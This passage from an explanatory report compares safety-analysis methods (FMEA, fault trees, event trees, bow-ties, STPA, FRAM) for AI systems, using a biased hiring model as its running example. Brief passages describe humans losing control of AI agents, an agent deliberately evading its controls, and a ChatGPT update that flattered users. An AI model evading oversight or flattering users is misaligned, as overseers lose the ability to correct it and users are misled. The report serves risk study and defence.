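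The team still gives the same three ratings but looks up their combination in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must either act or write down a strong reason why the current measures are enough. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other, and for a low priority, it may do nothing.

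Barsalou condensed the table into a one-page grid, which shows how far the two systems can differ:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Old score | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 | High |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 224 | Medium |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |

The change leaves Company A's four failures in the same order as before. The recruiter's acceptance and the biased verdict get a high priority, the retraining a medium one and the missing text a low one. The monthly comparison would still lower the biased verdict's priority from high to medium, even if nobody could act on the result.

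To see how much work the new system would save, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. A company following the old rule of acting on every score of 100 or more would have had 5,141 failures to deal with, compared with 3,199 if it acted only on the new system's high priorities. Acting on medium priorities as well would have saved no work. The old rule would also have skipped 249 high-priority failures. Real ratings aren't random, so a real company's figures could be quite different.

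### The supplement on monitoring and system response

In an ordinary FMEA, detection often means an inspection or test that catches a faulty part before it moves on. In a risk chain this would mostly count as prevention, because the customer never receives the part. The handbook has a supplement, FMEA-MSR ("monitoring and system response"), for faults that arise while the customer is using the product. SAE International (2021) added the same supplement to J1739, its own FMEA standard.

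The supplement keeps the severity rating but replaces occurrence with frequency and detection with monitoring. The monitoring rating depends on whether the car or its driver would notice the fault and react in time. This rating is the closest match in these older methods to the RCModel's discovery and response stages.

The supplement also separates a fault's effect without enough monitoring from its effect after the system has responded. Ansys, which makes software for the method, notes that when monitoring gets the best rating, 1, the action priority uses the severity of the milder effect. Holding back Company A's rejection letters until someone has compared the results for the batch would work in a similar way. If recruiters then reread a suspicious batch, the bias would cause a delay of some days instead of a wrongful rejection, and a lower severity rating would be fair.

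When one rating covers both noticing and reacting, a poor result doesn't show which of the two is weak. A company with excellent reports but no authority to act could get the same rating as one with the reverse problem. The supplement comes from car safety, where the aim is to react before anyone gets hurt. It also has no rating for repairing harm afterwards, such as reopening the applications of women whom Company A rejected months ago.

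### FMEA applied to AI

FMEA suits some AI systems better than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses it to rank the mistakes a self-driving car's vision system could make, such as reading a 60 km/h limit as 120. Each misreading is a separate event with a fairly clear danger, so it fits into one row of the table. Bias in a hiring system is harder to fit into a row because it consists of many small decisions.

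In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose an unscored failure-mode table for AI. Each row lists a failure mode, its typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. For unsafe actions by an AI agent, the causes include excessive permissions, the signals include an attempt to delete something, and the controls include human confirmation and a way to undo the action. The analysis also covers human and organisational causes, such as unclear rules about whom to alert.

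This comes closer to a risk chain than the older tables, because the signals have their own column. But the controls column mixes prevention with response. It lists confirmation, which can stop an unsafe action, alongside an undo function, which can only reverse one, so a reader could easily miss that a failure has no response. The proposal is also untested. Pan and colleagues include three case studies, on self-driving cars, an image classifier and errors in machine perception, but these illustrate statistical methods rather than the table.

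In one place, they estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. This is sound if both are real measurements, unlike the ratings multiplied in the old FMEA score. They also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several AI agents without evidence that the agents fail independently.

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used FMEA after launch to decide which alerts people should read. They tested a system of AI agents that checks business documents for an audit, looking for unrecorded debts and events after the accounting period. The system was at an early stage, with known faults in how its parts fitted together. They prepared 120 sets of synthetic documents, put errors into some of them and ran the system 220 times.

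Fixed rules gave each alert a severity level. The 243 "critical" alerts went to people and the 10,210 "marginal" ones went to automated tracking, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of about 43. However, the monitors couldn't distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that the faults between the parts hid the smaller errors, and that a company should fix those faults first.

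That is sensible advice, but the drop in alerts isn't evidence of better discovery. Sorting alerts by severity helps only with problems that cause an alert, and the planted errors had no visible effect on the alerts. The five researchers, four of whom work for Reins AI, report no data from real use.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For Company A, a small tree might look like this:

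- **Top event:** a qualified woman stays rejected because of the model's bias. Both of these must happen (AND):
  - The model wrongly fails her. Either cause is enough (OR):
    - it learned from unfair past decisions
    - it marks down a stand-in for sex, such as the name of a women's college
  - Nobody corrects the verdict. Either cause is enough (OR):
    - nobody notices the mistake
    - somebody notices but doesn't correct it

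The fault tree shows that once the model has made a mistake, a failure of either discovery or response is enough to leave the mistake uncorrected. A risk chain obscures this because drawing prevention, discovery and response in a line makes it look as if all three have to fail.

Analysts use the tree to find its minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. This tree has four:

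1. Unfair past decisions, and nobody notices.
2. Unfair past decisions, and somebody notices but doesn't act.
3. A stand-in for sex, and nobody notices.
4. A stand-in for sex, and somebody notices but doesn't act.

To block all four combinations, Company A has to remove both causes of the wrong verdict or both reasons it stays uncorrected. If it corrects the old labels and improves its monthly comparison, the fourth combination is still possible. A reviewer who saw one good prevention control and one good discovery control in a risk chain might miss this.

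A fault tree can also show a common cause, such as prejudice that affects both the old decisions and the recruiters' response to a warning. The analyst would put "recruiters are prejudiced against women" under both branches, which would give the tree a cut set with one member. That failure should get priority because it can cause the harm on its own.

The gates matter, and a description in words can leave them ambiguous. In their example of an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, Touzet and colleagues join four causes with one AND followed by two ORs. Read strictly, this means that a recommendation algorithm could destabilise the election just by amplifying the content, even if people had detected every fake. They probably meant something more complicated, which a drawing would have made clear.

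Fault trees are less useful where timing or degree matters. An application that Company A reopens counts as corrected whether that took two days or a year, and a small bias counts the same as a large one. The trees can also grow very large. The 126 trees in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose faults, come from various fields and average 140 nodes each.

### Event trees

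An event tree, such as the one behind the residual-harm calculation, runs forwards from an initial fault. Company A's began with 40 wrong verdicts:

| Does anyone discover the mistake? | Does anyone correct it? | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (20) | Yes | 12 |
| Yes (20) | No | 8 |
| No (20) | Not possible | 20 |

The 28 uncorrected verdicts need two different remedies. Better monitoring could help the 20 applicants whose cases nobody noticed, but not the 8 whose cases somebody noticed but didn't correct. Those 8 cases are probably also more embarrassing for the company, since someone there knew about the mistake.

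The analyst can add further branches. If 9 of the 12 corrections came before the rejection letter went out and 3 came afterwards, the tree would show that the company wrongly rejected 3 women and later corrected the mistake. Neither the fault tree nor the published risk chain makes this distinction.

An event tree doesn't show why a safeguard fails, so analysts often combine it with fault trees. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the event tree gives the order of events and analysts use a separate fault tree to estimate each safeguard's chance of failing. For Company A, a fault tree for "nobody discovers the mistake" might have an AND gate, because the recruiter, the monthly comparison and the applicant's complaint would all have to fail.

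The numbers in the table are harder to get than they look, because Company A's ordinary records can't include the 20 mistakes that nobody noticed. Like the residual-harm formula, the tree leaves out correct verdicts that recruiters wrongly overturn.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle. Causes fan out to the left and consequences to the right, so the drawing looks like a bow tie. Preventive barriers stand between the causes and the event, and recovery barriers between the event and its consequences. The diagram is in effect a fault tree and an event tree joined together, usually without the logic gates and numbers.

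With "the model in use underrates qualified women" in the middle, Company A's diagram might contain the following.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The model learned from unfair past decisions | Reread old rejections and correct the labels |
| Left | The model marks down a stand-in for sex | Test it with altered applications before release |
| Right | Qualified women miss interviews | Hold the letters and have recruiters reread the applications |
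| Right | New rejections train the next model | Stop the daily retraining |
| Right | Women rejected earlier remain without an offer | Reopen their applications |
| Right | The company breaks discrimination law | Tell the authorities and compensate the women |

The bow-tie diagram's main advantage is its right side, which can show several consequences, each with its own remedy. A risk chain follows one harmful outcome, and in the published fairness example it ends with the recruiter's decision. The bow-tie has an obvious place for the rejected applicants, whom the RCModel's map leaves out.

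A bow-tie diagram has no separate place for discovery, so the position of a discovery step depends on the central event. If that event is a biased model already being in use, the test before release goes on the left and the monthly comparison on the right. If the central event were instead "Company A sends rejection letters to qualified women", a comparison made before the letters went out would move to the left.

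Touzet and colleagues put "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" in the middle of their example. They list tests for abnormal behaviour among the preventive barriers, and shutdown procedures, human oversight and incident plans among the recovery barriers. Placing the tests there is consistent, because they come before the loss of control. But the example has no separate barrier for noticing that control has already been lost, and nobody will start a shutdown without knowing that it is needed.

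Company A's diagram has the same gap. It shows four separate recovery barriers, but none would operate unless somebody discovered the bias, and all four would probably depend on the same monthly comparison to trigger them. If that comparison failed, all four could fail. An analyst can find such shared weaknesses by writing beside each recovery barrier who would notice the problem, who would decide what to do and who would act, then checking whether the same name or report appears beside every barrier.

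### What developers of AI agents put in their bow-ties

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, asked 35 IBM developers working on AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, to draw bow-ties for their own products. In interviews of about an hour, the developers ranked five risks to their product and chose one that their team had tried to reduce. They then filled in its causes and consequences, with a control for each. The interview script had no separate question about how anyone would discover that the risk had become real.

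The most common controls made the agents less free or checked their work:

| Control | Developers | Likely stage in a risk chain |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how the agent adapts, for example with a fixed workflow | 15 | Prevention |
| Check whether the agent did the task correctly, often with another AI model | 14 | Prevention if the check comes before the action takes effect, otherwise discovery |
| Show users what the agent did or which sources it used | 13 | Discovery |
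| Have users approve or revise the agent's actions | 7 | Prevention |

The third column is an addition to the study. Some developers also made actions reversible, which is a form of response, but two of them pointed out that not every action can be undone.

Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. Many of the controls used language models themselves, and one developer complained that such a check was "another point of failure". It is therefore worth drawing a fault tree as well, because a bow-tie doesn't show whether an agent and its checker would make the same mistake. Another six developers admitted that their controls reduced a risk without removing it, including one who described the disclaimer they had relied on as "a crappy solution".

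Ownership was another problem. Fifteen developers said they had little control over risks from parts that other teams had built, or regarded some risks as outside their job. One depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw that the other team didn't consider urgent. A bow-tie diagram can include a barrier against such a flaw without showing that nobody is responsible for it. The RCModel handles this better because its last step assigns every control to someone.

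Lee and colleagues also found that developers thought more about risks to the product than about wider harms such as the loss of jobs or of users' privacy. The interviewer asked who would suffer from each consequence, but only after each developer had chosen the risk. The same could happen with a risk chain, since both methods depend on somebody choosing the right harm to analyse.

The study offers little evidence on whether bow-ties work. Lee and colleagues used them to get developers talking about controls, and didn't compare them with another method or test the controls. The developers all came from one company and had experience dealing with risks, so other teams may well have weaker controls.

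### Which method to choose

The table compares the methods in their usual forms.

| | Risk chain | FMEA | Fault tree | Event tree | Bow-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One harmful outcome | Each part or step | One outcome, traced backwards | One initial fault, traced forwards | One event, traced in both directions |
| Unit of analysis | Risk factor | Failure mode | Combination of failures | Success or failure of a safeguard | Barrier |
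| Discovery and response | Separate stages in the 2020 version | One detection rating; the supplement adds response | Only if the top event includes a failure to correct | Separate branches | Response on the right; discovery has no fixed place |
| Numbers | None | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Probabilities, if available | Probabilities or counts | Usually none |
| People and organisations | Strong on providers and users, but omits other people affected | Only if the team includes human steps | Possible, as yes-or-no events | Possible, as yes-or-no events | Easy to include, but owners may be missing |
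| Effort | Five to eleven steps in the published chains discussed here, plus meetings | Sometimes hundreds of rows | Often more than a hundred nodes | Quick to draw, hard to fill with real numbers | A sketch takes less than an hour |

The effort row is only a rough guide, because each of the IBM developers' sketches covered one familiar risk and a full analysis would take longer. No published trial seems to have had different teams use these methods on the same AI service, so the choice between them has to be based on how they work.

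A risk chain is the best choice when several departments or firms have to agree on who does what about a known harm. Company A's fairness problem is a good example, because the causes, the warnings and the power to act belong to different people.

FMEA is better when the team doesn't yet know what might go wrong, because it makes them look at every step. For an AI service, the team can skip multiplying the ratings, start with the most severe failures and add a column for response. Some companies now automate the ratings. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes one project that trained models on 1,532 recorded failures to predict the ratings. This may save time and make the ratings more consistent, but the final score is still calculated by multiplying rankings.

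A fault tree is worth drawing when a failure would do serious damage and the safeguards might share a weakness. Company A could draw one just for "nobody suspends a biased model", with perhaps ten causes, rather than for the whole service. An event tree is useful once the company has some data, because it shows whether more mistakes go undiscovered or are discovered but not resolved.

A bow-tie diagram is the easiest of the three methods to explain to managers and the best for a fault with many consequences. The team should add who would notice the fault, because the standard layout doesn't include this.

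Company A doesn't need all five methods. It could go through its hiring process once with a short FMEA, draw risk chains for the two or three worst harms, and put the numbers into an event tree after a few months of use. If the recruiters turned out to be the common weakness, a small fault tree would be the next step. All these methods work best when something identifiable fails, and are weaker when harm comes from parts that each work as intended but interact badly. Safety researchers developed STPA and FRAM for that problem.

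## Methods that reject the chain as a model of failure

A system can cause an accident even when every part does its job. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a case at a chemical plant in England. The computer that controlled the reactor was programmed to sound an alarm and leave all the settings as they were if anything went wrong. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But a catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

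No part was broken, so more reliable parts wouldn't have helped. The alarm rule was reasonable most of the time but dangerous at that moment. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "system accidents". In his theory, which Popchanovska and colleagues apply to AI, accidents become normal in systems where small problems can combine in unexpected ways and the parts are so tightly coupled that trouble in one spreads before anyone can step in.

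### The case against chains

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that chains can mislead even when something does fail. An investigator working backwards can always add an earlier event, so the investigator chooses where the chain starts. An investigator who aims to assign blame often stops at the first person who can be held responsible.

In 1995 an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo but typed only "R", the code for a different beacon, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including a pilot who didn't check the new course, charts that didn't match the flight computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each explanation fits the same sequence of events, so the sequence can't show which of them matter. Leveson thinks preventing another such crash requires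 considering all seven.

Chains also tend to leave out slow changes. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the company and its subsidiary had removed refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. The immediate trigger was a part that a worker left out while washing pipes, but Leveson argues that some other slip would eventually have had the same result. Nobody can prove this, but a similar leak the year before makes it plausible.

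Company A could drift in the same way if managers gave each recruiter slightly more applications every year. No single increase would look like a failure, but recruiters would eventually have no time to question the model. None of the 15 service provider elements on the RCModel's map concerns cost or time pressure, so an analyst could easily miss the drift.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) extend the argument to AI. They write that tracing a failure to a "root cause" captures only linear causes and leaves out feedback loops, competition between companies, and safety culture, meaning the attitudes of the people who build a system. They support this with safety research from other industries, not with AI incidents, but it's easy to construct an AI example from Company A.

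### How retraining can make a bias grow

Company A retrains its model every day on the decisions of recruiters who have already seen the model's verdicts, so the model learns partly from its own output.

This doesn't necessarily make a bias worse. Suppose the model passes a smaller share of women than of equally qualified men. The change in this gap from one round of training to the next depends on two numbers:

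Next gap = current gap × a × k

- a = the share of the gap that remains after recruiters have made their decisions
- k = how much the next model exaggerates the gap in those decisions

A model can exaggerate a gap between groups because it has to turn probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that, among candidates with the same background, recruiters passed 55% of men and 45% of women. A model that can infer sex from other details and gives everyone the more likely result would pass all of these men and none of these women.

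The table starts with a gap of two percentage points and sets k at 1.2. The numbers are invented.

| Rounds of training | Recruiters remove 10% of the gap (a = 0.9) | Recruiters remove 20% of the gap (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 4.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 0.9 points |

In the middle column, recruiters make every batch of results fairer than the model proposed, but the gap still grows, as it does whenever a × k is above 1. Someone who studied only the recruiters or only the model would miss this, because the recruiters do correct the model and the model learns its labels fairly well. A round is the time it takes for new decisions to replace the old training data, which would be much longer than a day. The growth would eventually slow down, because the gap can't exceed 100 points.

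Company A's own checks could make the problem look like progress. The release test for a new model measures how closely the model matches recruiters' past decisions, so the score may rise as recruiters follow the model more. The precision target can also hide the gap.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend loose coupling, which gives people more time to react. Company A might retrain its model about 30 times between two monthly comparisons of pass rates. If it retrained only after each comparison, somebody could stop a biased model from producing more labels.

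### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Leveson's alternative to the chain treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within safe limits, which requires accurate information about its condition. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of looking for weaknesses in that control before an accident happens. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

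The analyst first lists the losses the people involved want to avoid. For Company A, these could include qualified applicants losing a fair chance of a job and the company breaking the law. The analyst then names the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that could lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard would be that the hiring service treats equally qualified men and women differently. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a faulty part or a human error at this point, because that narrows the search too early.

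Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the service must treat equally qualified men and women alike. Leveson and Thomas add constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If two aircraft come too close, for example, someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision. These added constraints largely overlap with the RCModel's discovery and response stages.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. The table gives a small version for Company A.

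| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Head of personnel | Approves recruiters' decisions | The decisions recruiters submit |
| Recruiter | Passes or rejects an applicant | The application, the model's verdict and the highlighted keywords |
| AI development department | Retrains and releases the model | How well the model matches recruiters' past decisions |

The last two rows show the loop. The AI department judges the model by recruiters' decisions, but recruiters saw the model's recommendations before deciding. The table also contains no feedback from rejected applicants.

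The third step is to find unsafe control actions, meaning actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Here they are for retraining and releasing the model:

| How the action is unsafe | Example at Company A |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The department doesn't release a corrected model while the current one underrates women |
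| Someone takes it | The department releases a model that has learned from biased verdicts |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The department releases a model before anyone has compared its results for men and women |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Daily retraining continues after someone has reported a bias |

In the last step, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The AI department might release a biased model because it believes the model is accurate, based on a test score that is high because recruiters copied the previous model. A loss scenario can also start with a safe action that has no effect. For example, the head of personnel might suspend the model while a subsidiary continues to use verdicts it has already saved.

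STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, so Company A would still need figures such as a and k to know whether the gap was growing. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which examines STPA and FMEA for machine learning, notes that STPA doesn't focus on failures or likelihood.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

The closest real case to Company A is a welfare service in a Dutch city. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) analyses Avola, a tool that applies welfare law as a set of rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits. The caseworker makes the final decision. The city describes Avola in a public register of algorithms, and the researchers wanted to know what the register left out.

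Six people from the city government, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups added missing people, organisations and questions to a map of the system in three-hour workshops. The researchers then used the map for a full STPA. They identified three weaknesses that they couldn't have found from the register alone:

- Caseworkers may accept a wrong recommendation because they think Avola simply carries out the law. Disagreeing may also take more effort, since quality assurance staff check whether departures from its advice are justified.
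- Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. Possibly nobody combines them, so a repeated error might never reach the developer.
- Citizens and the ombudsman may lack the information they need to contest a decision. The city's own impact assessment described errors as too marginal to put a number on.

The weakness in handling complaints is an example of missing feedback. Each caseworker could answer every complaint properly while the city failed to notice that hundreds of people had the same problem. However, these are possible failures, and de Troya and colleagues don't show that anyone wrongly lost benefits. They also compared STPA with a public register, which is easy to improve on. An analyst drawing a risk chain might have found the same gap by asking how the city would discover a repeated error.

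In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a typical AI company that lets AI agents write its internal code. They concentrated on the loss of human control, noting that an earlier study by Mylius (2025) had focused on the loss of confidential information. They worked from public documents and did not analyse any particular company.

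One unsafe control action they identify is a stop order that reaches an agent after it has done damage. The oversight team may have made the right decision, but the warning waited in a queue or approval took too long. Tests of the model alone wouldn't reveal this, because the delay is in the organisation. A related analysis of published safety policies found that they named someone with authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but no one with authority to reduce it. Company A has a similar imbalance, since new models go live automatically but nobody clearly has the power to suspend them.

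Carlucci and colleagues ruled out fault trees, bow-ties and FMEA in advance because these methods concentrate on failures of individual parts. They didn't try these methods on the same case, so the study can't show that the methods would have missed the delay. The delay would certainly fit in the RCModel's response stage. Carlucci and colleagues also had no internal data to confirm that any of the problems occur.

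### FRAM and ordinary variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) moves further away from the idea of failure. Hollnagel, the psychologist who developed it, starts from the principle that success and failure arise in the same way, because people constantly adjust their work to suit the conditions. The analyst describes each activity, or function, by up to six aspects, which are its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, and then examines how ordinary variation in one function affects the others. At Company A, recruiters might skim applications during a busy week, the head of personnel might approve decisions in large batches, and the model might be less reliable for an unfamiliar type of job. Each variation is harmless on most days, but together they could let a wrong verdict through without anyone reading the application.

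Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to find a loop much like Company A's. An AI agent writes code and tests, the company adds them to its codebase, and the agent reads the codebase before its next task. Over months, the agent's habits could become the standard by which people judge its work. They also found limits to the method. FRAM requires observing how people really work, and it assumes that technology varies little, which isn't true of AI agents. It also doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

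Critics of chain models disagree about which models are chains. The table of contents of Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) lists FRAM under linear chain-of-failure models, along with the domino and Swiss cheese models.

### The reply, and a test of it

A defender of the RCModel could say that Leveson criticises a narrower method. Matsumoto and Ema allow a chain to branch and to run in more than one direction, and most of the elements on their map concern organisations and users. A risk factor can also be something other than a broken part, such as "nobody compares the results for men and women", even if comparing them was never anyone's job.

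They also intended the chain as a "common base" for discussion, a more modest aim than a complete theory of accidents. The residents in Kashiwa-no-ha used the model to write scenarios and choose controls, although they needed training and help. In the Dutch study, participants worked only on the map because the full STPA was too complex. Most already dealt with such systems professionally. One member of the ombudsman's staff called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking."

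Researchers also disagree about how much time and money STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas say it has taken much less of both than older methods while finding more causes, but they helped develop it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that researchers found it too slow for rapid software development and that developers often lack the expertise. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers AI teams a guide to the four steps. AI can also help with the analysis, but it brings its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and found that the tool might fail to log a call to its model, or email a report that still contained known errors.

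The retraining loop is a good test of whether flexible drawing rules are enough. Matsumoto and Ema described every part of the loop, but their fairness chain ends with the recruiter's final decision and has no line back to the training data.

Their list of scenarios contains every part of the loop. R001 is about unfair predictions, R002 about recruiters who rely too much on the model, and R004 about inaccurate feedback from the personnel department. Recruiters who rely on unfair predictions make unfair decisions, which become inaccurate feedback and lead to more unfair predictions. The method allows loops within a chain but calls for a separate chain for each scenario, so an analyst could draw all three chains correctly and still miss this loop.

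A line in the diagram from the recruiter back to the data would have helped only if the team had asked what information it represented. Drawing the loop is therefore useful for recording the problem once someone suspects it, but it is a poor way to find it. The published control for data balance, which adjusts the proportions of men and women, would still leave the model learning from labels that repeat its earlier outputs.

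STPA is more likely to reveal the loop because the analyst has to write down the feedback for every control action. A hurried analyst could still miss it by entering "test score" without asking where the score came from. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures, much as 諸角 found with risk scenarios.

### Using the methods together

Leveson and Thomas regard chains of failures as a subset of their own model, so the two approaches are compatible. A chain is enough to describe the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved a clear sequence of separate failures. It is less suitable for the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, where a combination of changes may have caused the problem.

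Company A could combine the methods without doing a full STPA. The RCModel's first step already includes a diagram of the system and a division of roles. The analyst could add what each person or department controls and what feedback they receive, then trace that feedback to its source. If the feedback comes from the thing they are supposed to judge, the loop needs its own scenario, such as "The gap in pass rates between similarly qualified men and women widens as the company retrains the model."

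The analyst can then draw an ordinary risk chain for this scenario:

- **Prevention:** train the model only on decisions that recruiters made before seeing its verdict. The labels could still contain recruiters' own prejudices, but they would no longer copy the model's.
- **Discovery:** give the same set of test applications to each model saved over the past year and see whether the gap has grown.
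- **Response:** stop the daily retraining, remove the affected labels and reread the rejected applications.

The RCModel's role chart is useful here because finding a loop with STPA doesn't settle which department will pay to break it. A few months after launch, someone should also watch recruiters at work, as a FRAM analyst would, and check how long they spend on each application and how often they overrule the model. If Company A bought a model that isn't retrained on its own results, it could skip the search for a retraining loop, but it would still need to watch for recruiters gradually giving up their own judgement.
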